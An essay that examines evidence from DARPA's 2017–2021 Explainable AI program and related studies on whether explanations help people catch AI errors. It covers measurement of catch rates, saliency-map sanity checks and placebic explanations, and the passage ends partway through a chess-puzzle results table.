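# What the Explainable AI Research Program Showed About Human Oversight

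## The DARPA program and the case for explanations as oversight

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, paid twelve teams to work on it. Eleven built systems that explain their outputs. The twelfth, a group of psychologists in Florida, studied what makes an explanation work and how to measure whether it does. Much of the case for the program was that explanations would improve oversight, because someone who can see why a machine gave an answer should be better placed to notice when the answer is wrong. Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

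The program and the user studies around it showed that explanations can help people find faults under particular conditions, such as when the same fault recurs across explanations and the reader knows the subject well enough to recognise it. They did not show that explanations generally help people catch errors, as oversight requires. The program's own lessons were mixed. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek, the program's manager in 2021, reported that users preferred systems that explain, that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them could hold users back. He also listed explanations as more helpful when the AI is incorrect, but people may still accept most wrong answers even if explanations help more with those than with right ones.

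### What DARPA wanted, and for whom

The program began with DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems to the field's success. Early AI systems reasoned by logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, so the list of steps served as an explanation. Those systems were also expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. The methods that replaced them, especially deep neural networks, form their own internal representations from data. They work much better but don't produce a record of their reasoning that people can read. DARPA wanted techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems.

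The phrase "end users" is important. Many researchers were already building tools for engineers who debug models, and David Gunning, who ran the program in its first years, was glad to leave that work to them. He told TechTalks in *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that the program had decided early to focus on lay users, who have no expertise in machine learning. The call described two such people.

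One is an intelligence analyst. Algorithms sift through video and other data and recommend items, and the analyst decides which to pursue and which to report as evidence. The analyst has to reject the algorithms' frequent false alarms and also detect drift, which is when a model gets worse because the world has changed since its training data was collected. Rejecting a false alarm means recognising a single wrong answer, whereas detecting drift means noticing a recurring fault, one that makes a model fail across a whole class of cases. An explanation could easily help with one task and be useless for the other. Early in the program, an analyst told Gunning that she cared about explanations because her name went on whatever she passed up the line, and she, not the algorithm, would be blamed if a recommendation turned out to be a mistake.

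The other user is an operator who tests autonomous vehicles and decides how and when to use them on later missions. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article for readers in defense and intelligence, Gunning imagined a drone returning from a long mission and an operator who wants a debrief on why it succeeded, failed or turned around. This oversight is indirect because the mission is already over. The operator can no longer overrule the drone and can only use the explanation to decide about the next mission.

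Gunning did not expect the machines to get more accurate. He said the number of false alarms stays the same, The Washington Times (2018) reported, so any gain in catching errors had to come from the person. Gunning also told TechTalks that Defense Department policy keeps lethal autonomous systems under human supervision at all times, though he considered that question outside DARPA's remit. But supervision of any system, lethal or not, is of little use if the supervisor cannot tell a good decision from a bad one.

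The program promised less on this point than its slogans suggest. The day after DARPA's call appeared, Gunning (2016) briefed bidders with the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which listed six questions a user might ask a system, including "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The slides marked the correction of mistakes with a "perhaps" and described identifying and correcting errors as "extra credit". In the call itself, DARPA ranked the ability to identify and correct mistakes as the most sophisticated on its list, above explaining single decisions and conveying a model's general strengths and weaknesses, and warned that correction in particular might not be achievable. A team could therefore do respectable work without achieving the capability that matters most for oversight.

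### Five kinds of explanation

Most explanations that researchers have tested on people are post-hoc, which means that a separate method or the model itself explains the model's output after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. DARPA funded work on both. Post-hoc explanations come in several forms, which differ in what a reader can learn from them.

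A saliency map highlights the parts of an image or text that, according to some method, mattered most to a model's output. If a network labels a photograph "cat", for example, the map might highlight the ears and whiskers. One way to find these parts, which Gunning described to Scientific American, is to divide the image into pieces, feed them to the network one at a time and see how it responds. This requires only the network's inputs and outputs, but other methods calculate the highlights from its internal activity.

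Feature weights are a short list of the inputs that counted for and against an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the case of a model that diagnoses flu: sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Their method, LIME, can produce such a list for any classifier. It makes many altered copies of the case by deleting features at random, asks the model for its output on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

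L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the real model, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in the neighbourhood of the case, π defines that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The two terms pull against each other. A longer list would imitate the model better, and fewer people could make sense of it.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example. A bank's system turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The explanation is meant for the applicant, who may want to contest the decision or get a better one next time, and someone supervising the bank's model needs to learn something rather different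 from it.

In explanation by similar examples, a system justifies a decision by showing other cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update by Gunning (2017), describes a system from a Rutgers University team that labeled a face "angry" and displayed faces that resembled it and faces that did not.

The last kind of explanation is the written rationale, an ordinary sentence. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha quote one from a team at the contractor Raytheon BBN: "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The team built its sentences from parts of the network that it had matched to concepts such as wheels. Researchers at Berkeley also trained a second network to write explanations for the first. These methods give very different grounds for believing the sentence, but a reader can't tell from the sentence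 alone which method produced it.

### The argument, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people usually know something about the subject already, so if an explanation is faithful and intelligible, they can check the model's reasoning against what they know and accept or reject the prediction. A doctor who sees that a model's flu diagnosis rests on a sneeze and a headache can judge whether those symptoms are enough.

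Gunning's favourite example was a classifier that was meant to tell wolves from huskies but responded to snow, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow and no husky did. He told AFCEA that just seeing where the system was "paying attention" would show the user where it might make mistakes. The example matches one from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately chose training pictures that would produce this fault. It illustrates well how explanations are supposed to help users find faults, but it is close to a best case because the fault is crude, a heat map can display it, and everybody knows that snow is not part of a wolf.

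The program had its own account of how explanations work. In the model that Gunning and Aha present, the explanation shapes the user's mental model, meaning the user's beliefs about how the system works and when it succeeds or fails. The mental model affects how well the user performs the task, and from all this comes appropriate trust and reliance. That chain starts with an explanation already in the user's hands. For oversight one has to go a step further back and ask whether the explanation is true of the system, which gives an argument with four premises:

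1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it closely matches what actually produced the output.
2. The reader forms a correct mental model from it.
3. That mental model lets the reader tell when the system is wrong.
4. The reader then acts, by rejecting the answer, flagging it or taking the system out of use.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold.

An explanation may not be faithful to the model it describes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that calls a photograph "retro" whenever it has a sepia tint. LIME explains images by marking patches as present or absent, so it can't represent a tint that covers the whole image, but it will still return a list of patches. Even a careful reader would wrongly conclude from them that the model was responding to something like old cars or hats. Some of the work DARPA solicited openly carried this risk. Its call suggested that systems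 might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a model's reasoning, and a plausible explanation is not necessarily the true one.

A faithful explanation can still leave the reader with a false picture. LIME's weights describe how the model behaves near one case. In a complicated model, the absence of fatigue may count against flu for one patient but not for another, yet a reader who sees only the first explanation may naturally assume that it always does. The program partly relied on users generalising in this way. Gunning told TechTalks that some systems would explain only individual decisions and leave users to build up an overall idea from them. An explanation can also be too long to give an accurate picture, as a list of a thousand weights would be even if each weight were exact.

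The third premise looks the most innocent, and it seems to me the easiest to overlook, so it deserves the most suspicion.

 

An explanation can show how a system reaches its answers without showing whether they are correct. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what the system's output depends on, and that this dependence need not reflect reality. They give the example of someone who believes a person is more trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. Readers can see that this is a bad reason, but the loan case is harder to judge because they learn only that £45,000 would have been enough, not whether this applicant would have repaid. According to Turek, radiologists in one of the program's studies could predict the algorithm better than they could predict the condition it was looking for.

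Whether an explanation helps someone catch an AI's mistake depends on what that person already knows. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) opens with a student who asks an AI assistant how to distinguish two architectural styles, gets a plausible but incorrect explanation, learns it and fails the exam. An art historian would have spotted the error, but the student asked because she lacked that knowledge, and the explanation left her worse informed than before.

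Finally, a reader may have good reason to doubt an output and still not act. An analyst with a long queue may approve an item that looks slightly off because checking it takes twenty minutes and the system is usually right. The analyst who spoke to Gunning had a strong motive to act, since she would be blamed for mistakes. Many people who review AI outputs have a weaker motive, and some have no authority to overrule the system.

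*Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) divides failures into those specific to the system and those specific to the user. An unfaithful explanation is a system failure, and a misread or ignored one is mostly a user failure. Neither category fits well when someone understands a model but can't tell that it is wrong. The explanation may be accurate and the user attentive, but it may contain nothing that bears on whether the answer is right.

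The argument needs all four premises to hold at once, so evidence for one of them gives it only limited support. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). This figure doesn't predict how many errors people will catch, because the premises are not independent in practice and people catch some errors without any explanation. But it shows why an experiment in which users understood a system better cannot replace one that counts the errors they caught.

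### How to count caught errors

A broken chain can also do harm. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) makes the point about trust: *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021)

 holds that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified. An explanation that makes every answer look more reasonable will raise it everywhere, including on the wrong answers, and the person may then catch fewer errors than before. To see whether that has happened, one has to count decisions on right and wrong answers separately.

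The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person rejects or flags. The false rejection rate is the share of its correct outputs that the person rejects or flags. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each answer, first without explanations and then with them.

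| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 8 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 84 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.44 |

The reviewer makes 84 correct decisions both with and without the explanations. But with them, she accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, up from 12. Her overreliance has increased, and her accuracy stays the same only because she also accepts two more right answers.

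The last row separates two things that could have moved. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, supposes that every answer gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more of it on average than right ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and she rejects whatever exceeds her threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in units of their common spread. It tells how well she can distinguish wrong answers from right ones, wherever she sets the threshold. The formula is

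d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Without explanations this gives −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39, and with them −0.52 − (−1.96) = 1.44. Her ability to tell right from wrong hardly changed. Her threshold did: measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it rose from about 0.95 to 1.24, so an answer now has to look more suspicious before she rejects it. The explanations made her readier to accept.

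Explanations that really helped would have raised her d′. With a d′ of 2 and the same 5% false rejection rate, she would have caught about 13 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 8.

Whether the swap in the example was bad depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If rejecting a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the swap did not change the total harm. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful, the total rises from 64 units to 72. An analyst deciding which reports to pass to superiors is probably closer to the second situation.

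A reviewer's accuracy becomes a worse guide to oversight as the AI improves. If the same reviewer, with the same two pairs of rates, checks an AI that is right 99 times in 100, explanations raise her accuracy from about 94.5% to 96.8%, while her catch rate still falls from 40% to 30%. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report a success, although she could score higher still, at 99%, by accepting every answer unread.

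## What the program measured and what it reported

A study that reports only how often its users were right can miss a fall in the number of errors they caught, so it matters what DARPA asked its teams to measure. In its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA acknowledged that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was itself a research problem. At a briefing for bidders the next day, it proposed five kinds of measure: user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance, trust and "correctability". Only correctability, which was optional, was directly about errors.

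### The five measures

Satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect. Users rate how clear and useful an explanation is, and by 2019 Gunning and Aha had added completeness and accuracy to the ratings. But users can't see what produced the output, so they can't check whether the explanation is accurate, only whether it sounds right. If a system gives a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer, users may well rate the explanation highly and accept the answer. Gunning and Aha also listed "goodness", which means checking an explanation against criteria fixed in advance. An explanation can meet such criteria without helping anyone make a better decision.

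The mental-model measures assess what the user has learned about the system: why it made a particular decision, how it works overall, its strengths and weaknesses, what it will do next, and how to intervene. One test of whether users know what it will do next is forward simulation, in which they predict the model's output on a new case. People can do this well without knowing the right answer. For example, someone who has learned that a flu model counts sneezing as evidence can predict that it will diagnose flu in a patient with hay fever. The prediction is scored against the model's diagnosis, not the patient's actual condition.

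Knowing where a system is weak is more useful to an overseer. An analyst who has learned that a model does badly on night-time video could reasonably send all the night-time clips to a colleague. But she still can't tell which of the model's night-time answers are wrong, and if she rejects them all, she will throw out the right ones too.

For task performance, DARPA wanted to know whether explanations improve the user's decisions. This is closer to oversight, provided that a team counts decisions on right and wrong answers separately. DARPA also allowed "artificial decision tasks", which are exercises that diagnose how well the user understands the system. Results from those exercises belong with the mental-model measures, so the meaning of a reported gain in task performance depends on what the task was.

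The trust measure could have been very useful for assessing oversight. The briefing called it only "appropriate future use and trust", but Gunning and Aha later defined it as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. Under that definition, a team could record which right and wrong answers its users accepted, which would have been enough to calculate a catch rate. But the definition also allowed a team to use a questionnaire, which would have shown only how much users trusted the system.

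The remaining category, correctability, was labeled "extra credit" and consisted of identifying errors, correcting errors and continuous training. "Identifying errors" is nearly the same as the catch rate. By 2019, Gunning and Aha's table of measurement categories had no row for correctability. The same article reprinted the old chart with the extra credit category included, so the missing row doesn't show that DARPA had disowned the idea. Their definition of appropriate trust also partly overlaps with correctability. Still, a team could fill in every row of the 2019 table without reporting how many errors its users caught.

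### Who ran the tests

DARPA expected to pay each developer team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. Universities led seven of the eleven teams (Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Rutgers, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas), and the other four came from Charles River Analytics, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), SRI International and Raytheon BBN. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both.

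The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, the company MacroCognition, and Michigan Technological University. Its first large product was *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review on what makes an explanation good. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's independent evaluator.

In the program's first phase, evaluation was less independent than the word might suggest, because each developer team tested its own system. The laboratory wrote an evaluation framework with the psychologists' help, and the teams used it as a template for their experiments. Each team chose a test problem, trained a model on it, built the explanations and then tested them on users. Most academic research works this way, and there is nothing improper about it, but researchers who choose the task for their own system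 will naturally prefer one where its explanations can help users.

The template had four conditions. In three of them, people used the explainable system with an explanation for every output, with only partial explanations, or with no explanations. The partial explanations let a team find out which parts made a difference. In the fourth condition, people used a state-of-the-art system that couldn't produce explanations.

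For oversight, the useful comparison is between the same system with and without its explanations. The condition without them is AI-only support, in which people see only the recommendation. Comparing the explainable system with the non-explainable baseline helps in deciding which system to buy, but it is easy to misread as a test of explanations. If the explainable system is right in 85% of cases and the baseline in 90%, users who accept every recommendation will do worse with the explainable system even if the explanations have no effect on them.

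None of the four conditions has people do the task without AI. A team that followed the plan exactly could therefore learn whether explanations helped its users spot a wrong recommendation, but not whether they would have done better without a recommendation.

### What DARPA gave up

In its call for proposals, DARPA planned a stricter second phase, in which the evaluator would set common test problems, supply the data and participants, and analyse the results. The evaluator would also run existing machine-learning methods on the same problems to give every team the same baseline. DARPA told bidders to avoid problems tailored to a single project and to consider ones that might grow into an open international competition.

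Gunning and Aha wrote in 2019 that the developers and the evaluator would now select the second phase's problems together. Their schedule listed the phase as "Government Evaluations" instead of its earlier name, "Comparative Evaluations". DARPA eventually dropped the comparison on common problems, according to a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Turek and two colleagues in *Applied AI Letters*.

There were good reasons to drop the common problem. A year into the program, Oregon State was explaining how an agent played a real-time strategy game, PARC was explaining simulated drone flights, the Dallas team was working on videos of cooking and laboratory work, and Texas A&M was working with posts from Twitter and Facebook. A problem broad enough to cover all this work would probably have suited none of the teams. Also, if explanations helped people with drones, recipes and tweets, that would be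 better evidence of a general effect than eleven successes on one set of photographs.

However, that argument works only if the teams measure the same thing. Gunning and Aha relay early claims from several teams, including that SRI's explanations substantially improved task performance and that Rutgers's examples made people reason more accurately about a model. They give no numbers for either claim. Even with numbers, nobody could say which method was better, because a larger gain might come from an easier task, a weaker AI or users who knew more about the subject.

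Shared problems would also have held fixed the set of wrong answers, which an overseer cares about most. If every team's users had faced the same hundred mistakes, DARPA could have counted how many they caught with each kind of explanation. Instead, each team's AI made its own mistakes. Some mistakes are obvious and others are ones an expert would miss, so even a full set of catch rates from eleven different experiments would have been hard to compare.

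DARPA wanted the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model, and to demonstrate each year in the second phase that the model could predict how well the teams' explanations performed. The 2019 schedule already listed a "theoretical" model instead, and the retrospective reports that the team did not achieve the computational one. The team's diagram of how explanations lead to appropriate trust is a reasonable guide to what to measure, but it can't be used to predict which of two explanations will expose more errors, so developers still have to test each new kind of explanation on people.

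The program built ways of grading things other than results. The Naval Research Laboratory created an Explanation Scoring System, which, despite its name, graded the design of the teams' user studies rather than how well the users did. This was sensible, since study design is one of the few things that can be compared when every team runs a different experiment. But a flawless experiment would deserve a top score even if it found that explanations did nothing or did harm.

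The psychologists' own instrument for comparing systems has the same limitation. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) proposed rating each system on the support it gives users who are trying to work out for themselves how it behaves. The rating describes the support a system offers and doesn't measure whether users benefit from it.

### What the studies found

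According to its retrospective, the program ran three evaluations with users, one in the first phase and two in the second, with about 12,700 participants in all. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or over video. The other 10,800 did it alone, many of them presumably on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

This was unusual, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory has since reported that researchers often don't test explainable AI on people. Robert Hoffman, who led the psychology team, searched the web for reports on explanation from the years of the program. He told a defense audience in *Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, 2022) that he found only 28 that showed a machine-generated explanation, and only six that measured how well people and AI performed together while varying the type of explanation.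 A search on two keywords will miss many reports, so the exact counts don't mean much, but six is very few for a question on which a whole research program depended.

Neither Turek's 2021 slides nor the running text of the retrospective gives a single figure, combined across the studies, for how much explanations helped users. The only evaluation report that the slides cite beside the list of lessons from the user studies covers the first phase's evaluations. David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory wrote it with two contractors in May 2019, before two of the three evaluations took place.

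The program reported no figure for caught errors, although it had enough participants to produce one. Spread evenly over eleven teams and three evaluations, 12,700 participants come to about 385 per team in each evaluation. If a team divided them evenly among the four conditions and showed each person 20 answers, four of them wrong, it would have about 385 decisions on wrong answers in each condition. The margin of error on the difference in catch rates between two conditions would be about 7 points, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A typical team could therefore have detected a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%.

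The program's leaders did publish Turek's list of lessons. Two of them, about the difficulty of the task and the effort of interpreting explanations, together imply that explanations help only in a fairly narrow range of cases, when people need the help and the explanation is easy enough for them to use.

The lesson that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong comes closest to a claim that they help people catch errors. Turek added that they are particularly valuable for edge cases, unusual inputs at the margins of what a system can handle. But "helpful" could mean that users rejected more wrong answers, understood afterwards why the system had failed, or simply rated the explanation higher. The slides don't specify which, or how much more helpful the explanations were.

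Another lesson was that measures can change over time. Turek doesn't elaborate, but this is a problem for any study that lasts only an hour. A reviewer who reads every explanation carefully on the first day may be skimming them by the second month, and detecting that change takes a long and expensive study.

Researchers at Berkeley let people give a self-driving system advice in the form of written rules. Turek reported that this made the car safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. If the car did become safer, some of the extra trust was deserved. But people who give useful advice have usually already noticed what the car does wrong, so this approach still depends on someone catching the mistake.

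The other finding was that explanation methods can make the AI itself more accurate. Guided Zoom, also from Berkeley, compares the evidence in an image that led a classifier to its answer with the evidence for that class in the training data. If the two don't match, it can change the answer. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, which removed between 11% and 15% of the errors. Here a program used the explanations to catch mistakes, and no human had to read them. For an organisation that only wants fewer errors, this may be a better use of explanations than showing them to staff. The remaining errors still need a human reviewer, who will probably find them harder to spot than the ones the program removed.

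### How much rigor is enough

The psychology team was unhappy with the state of user studies. Hoffman complained of experimenters who left out the instructions they had given participants, lacked proper controls, varied several things at once, or relied on results of "marginal significance". He thought the major problem was over-design, with too many conditions, hypotheses and questionnaires in a single study. He was describing research on explainable AI in general, but some of his criticism applied to the program too. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) noted in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* that teams within a single funded program, which they did not name, drew their graphs in such different styles that their results were hard to compare.

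Their main advice was to test AI systems with people who do the job, in conditions that resemble the job. They objected to evaluations that use only Mechanical Turk workers and to "toy" tasks simplified for experimental control. This seems right for oversight, because an online worker who has never analysed surveillance video is a poor substitute for an analyst who does it every day. About 85% of DARPA's participants took part unsupervised. Some of them may have been experts, but researchers have little chance to check this in an unsupervised experiment.

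Hoffman and colleagues also wanted evaluators to consider practical significance and set high standards. One person they interviewed would refuse to use an AI system that he couldn't understand within ten tries. Another would reject any new tool that didn't let people succeed at 85% of their key tasks on first use. By such standards, a statistically significant gain of two percentage points would not justify adopting a tool.

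Their advice on sample size is more debatable. They recommended small studies, each aimed at a particular hypothesis, and argued that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the system's design. They offered as a model a redesign of the operators' workstation on AWACS, the US Air Force's airborne radar and command aircraft. Eighteen operators had hundreds of hours of experience with the old interface and only about five with the new one, yet they did notably better with the new one than past records showed for the old. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) developed the same position in *Minimum Necessary Rigor*, arguing that some of the constraints of laboratory research are inappropriate for evaluating people and AI at work.

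This is good advice for detecting a large improvement in something people do often. The AWACS designers had found 40 separate problems with the old interface, so fixing them could help a lot. But a good AI rarely gives wrong answers, and the harm an explanation does can be modest and still important. Ten reviewers who each see four wrong answers make only 40 decisions that count toward the catch rate. If they reject 40% of those answers, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so a fall to 30% would be within it. The team could report that its users liked the system and worked faster without learning that they were missing more errors.

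A team that can recruit only ten radiologists can reduce the margin of error to about 5 points by showing each of them 40 wrong answers. That figure again treats each person's decisions as independent. The test also becomes less realistic, because reviewers who keep running into errors will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work.

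## Whether explanations describe the model and help people predict it

The program's teams and other researchers ran experiments that test the first two premises of the argument for explanations, which are that an explanation is faithful to the model and that it gives the reader a correct mental model. These premises need separate tests because readers may learn nothing from a faithful explanation. Many other studies only asked people how satisfied they were with an explanation, which tests neither premise, because people can be satisfied with a false one.

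### Whether a saliency map depends on the model

Researchers used to judge saliency maps largely by eye. If a network labeled a photograph "bird" and the map highlighted the bird, the map seemed right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is weak evidence. The paper compared several popular kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that traces the outlines in a picture. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the outlines, even though an edge detector doesn't use a model.

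They then devised a test of whether a map depends on the model it is supposed to explain. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the test destroys these in stages:

1. Make a saliency map for one image with a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make a new map for the same image.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and so on, until the whole network is random and can no longer recognise anything.
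4. Compare each new map with the first, by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

If the map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned, because by the end nothing the network learned is left.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because the labels it learned are unrelated to the images. A method that produces much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one can't be explaining how the trained network tells digits apart.

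The simplest method, which calculates the gradient (how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly), passed both tests. GradCAM, which works from one of the network's later layers, also passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. It also calculates the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives more attractive pictures. An engineer who used it to find out why a network was failing could have been looking at little more than the outlines of the photograph.

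Two other methods, integrated gradients and a simpler relative, had mixed results. Both in effect multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's shapes stay visible in the map even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of the network. But the map's signs, which show whether a region counted for or against the answer, became scrambled almost as soon as the randomising began, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

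*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) challenged the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the choice of images had confounded the test. Most of the images contained a single object in the middle. A trained network should respond to that object, and a random network may respond to it too because nothing else is there. The method would then produce similar maps for the two networks even if it were perfectly sensitive to the model.

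Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew what the right map was. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the maps from a random network highlighted both halves of the picture, and the maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that comparing trained and random networks may be too weak a test to choose between methods, since both passed once the task was suitable, but not that guided backpropagation is a good method.

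Their argument shows that the method doesn't ignore the model altogether, but someone using it on an ordinary photograph of one object still gets nearly the same map from a working network as from a ruined one.

Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check and notes that other work has found shortcomings in it. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical image classifier, one kind of map scored 0.963 for similarity before and after full randomisation, where 1 would mean no change in the pattern. That score suggests the map hardly depends on the model. But the most highlighted tenth of the image overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would produce, which indicates that the map does depend on the model.

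*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. This seems right, since the tests can detect a map that is unrelated to the model, but a map that highlights two-thirds of what mattered and a good deal that didn't would pass easily.

### An agent that had memorised its moves

A faithful explanation also requires a model that has something to describe, and one of DARPA's own teams, led by Charles River Analytics, found that this is not always the case. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) write that they spent a week playing 1980s video games to find one worth explaining. They chose Amidar, in which the player covers a board of passages while avoiding enemies, and trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning,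 or trial and error guided by the score.

The agent played about as well as a person, and its play looked clever. It would move towards an enemy and turn into a side passage at the last moment. The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, such as "The agent went west to avoid the enemy, and if the enemy had not been there, it would have kept going." But their software did not produce sensible explanations, because the agent did not react consistently to the altered situations.

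After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect that the problem was in the agent rather than the software. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. Each time the agent's score fell sharply, even though a board without enemies ought to be easier. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for choosing them. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what the character would do in a different scene.

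A faithful explanation of such an agent would be that it went west because it had learned to go west at that point, from which the user learns almost nothing. Saying that it was dodging enemies would be more satisfying but false. The team avoided this mistake only because it changed the game and watched what happened. A method that generated plausible sentences from the agent's moves could easily have produced the false explanation.

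The team found the same problem outside Amidar. They tried several learning algorithms in other games and simulations, and all of them did badly when the test differed even subtly from the training. Some did better than others, and variety in training helped. In CoinRun, a game that can generate many versions of its levels, an agent trained on 10,000 versions with one algorithm succeeded on 90% of new versions, compared with 80% for the type of algorithm the team had used in Amidar. An agent that generalises in this way might be explainable in terms of rules.

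David Jensen of the Charles River team had also co-written *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a study of how researchers interpret saliency maps of game-playing agents. The study reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was "focusing" and proposed what it had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

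Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this sort by changing the game. One claim was that agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Good agents often open such a tunnel, and saliency maps highlight the area around it. If an agent has learned to aim at the tunnel, the highlighting should follow when someone moves the tunnel sideways. When the researchers moved the bricks, the highlighting grew weaker on one side of the screen and stronger on the other, so it depended at least partly on where the tunnel was.

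The second claim was about an Amidar agent, trained with a different algorithm from Charles River's. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to tell where it was in the game. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, to different degrees, but the maps hardly changed, so someone watching only the maps would not have noticed the problem.

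The researchers also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. In 1,000 frames of play, the relation between salience and distance was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. It almost disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away.

The saliency maps may still accurately show how the model's output responds to changes in pixels. The tunnel, the aiming and the fear of enemies are the reader's interpretations. So the first premise may well hold here, but the second fails. Better explanations don't always fix this problem. In pilot tests for Charles River's later study with the game StarCraft II, some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way.

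### Explanations without content

Users can also be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information, which psychologists call a "placebic" explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested such explanations with chess puzzles on Mechanical Turk. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles and then took a test of up to five more without help. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

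When participants made a mistake during practice, an AI assistant recommended the right move. One group got only the recommendation. A second also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which they could have inferred from the recommendation itself. A third group got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment did not depend on the quality of any explanation method.

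They gave higher scores for solving each puzzle faster and in fewer moves, and discarded abandoned or brute-forced attempts. That left 208 test attempts by 70 people.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average score in the test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

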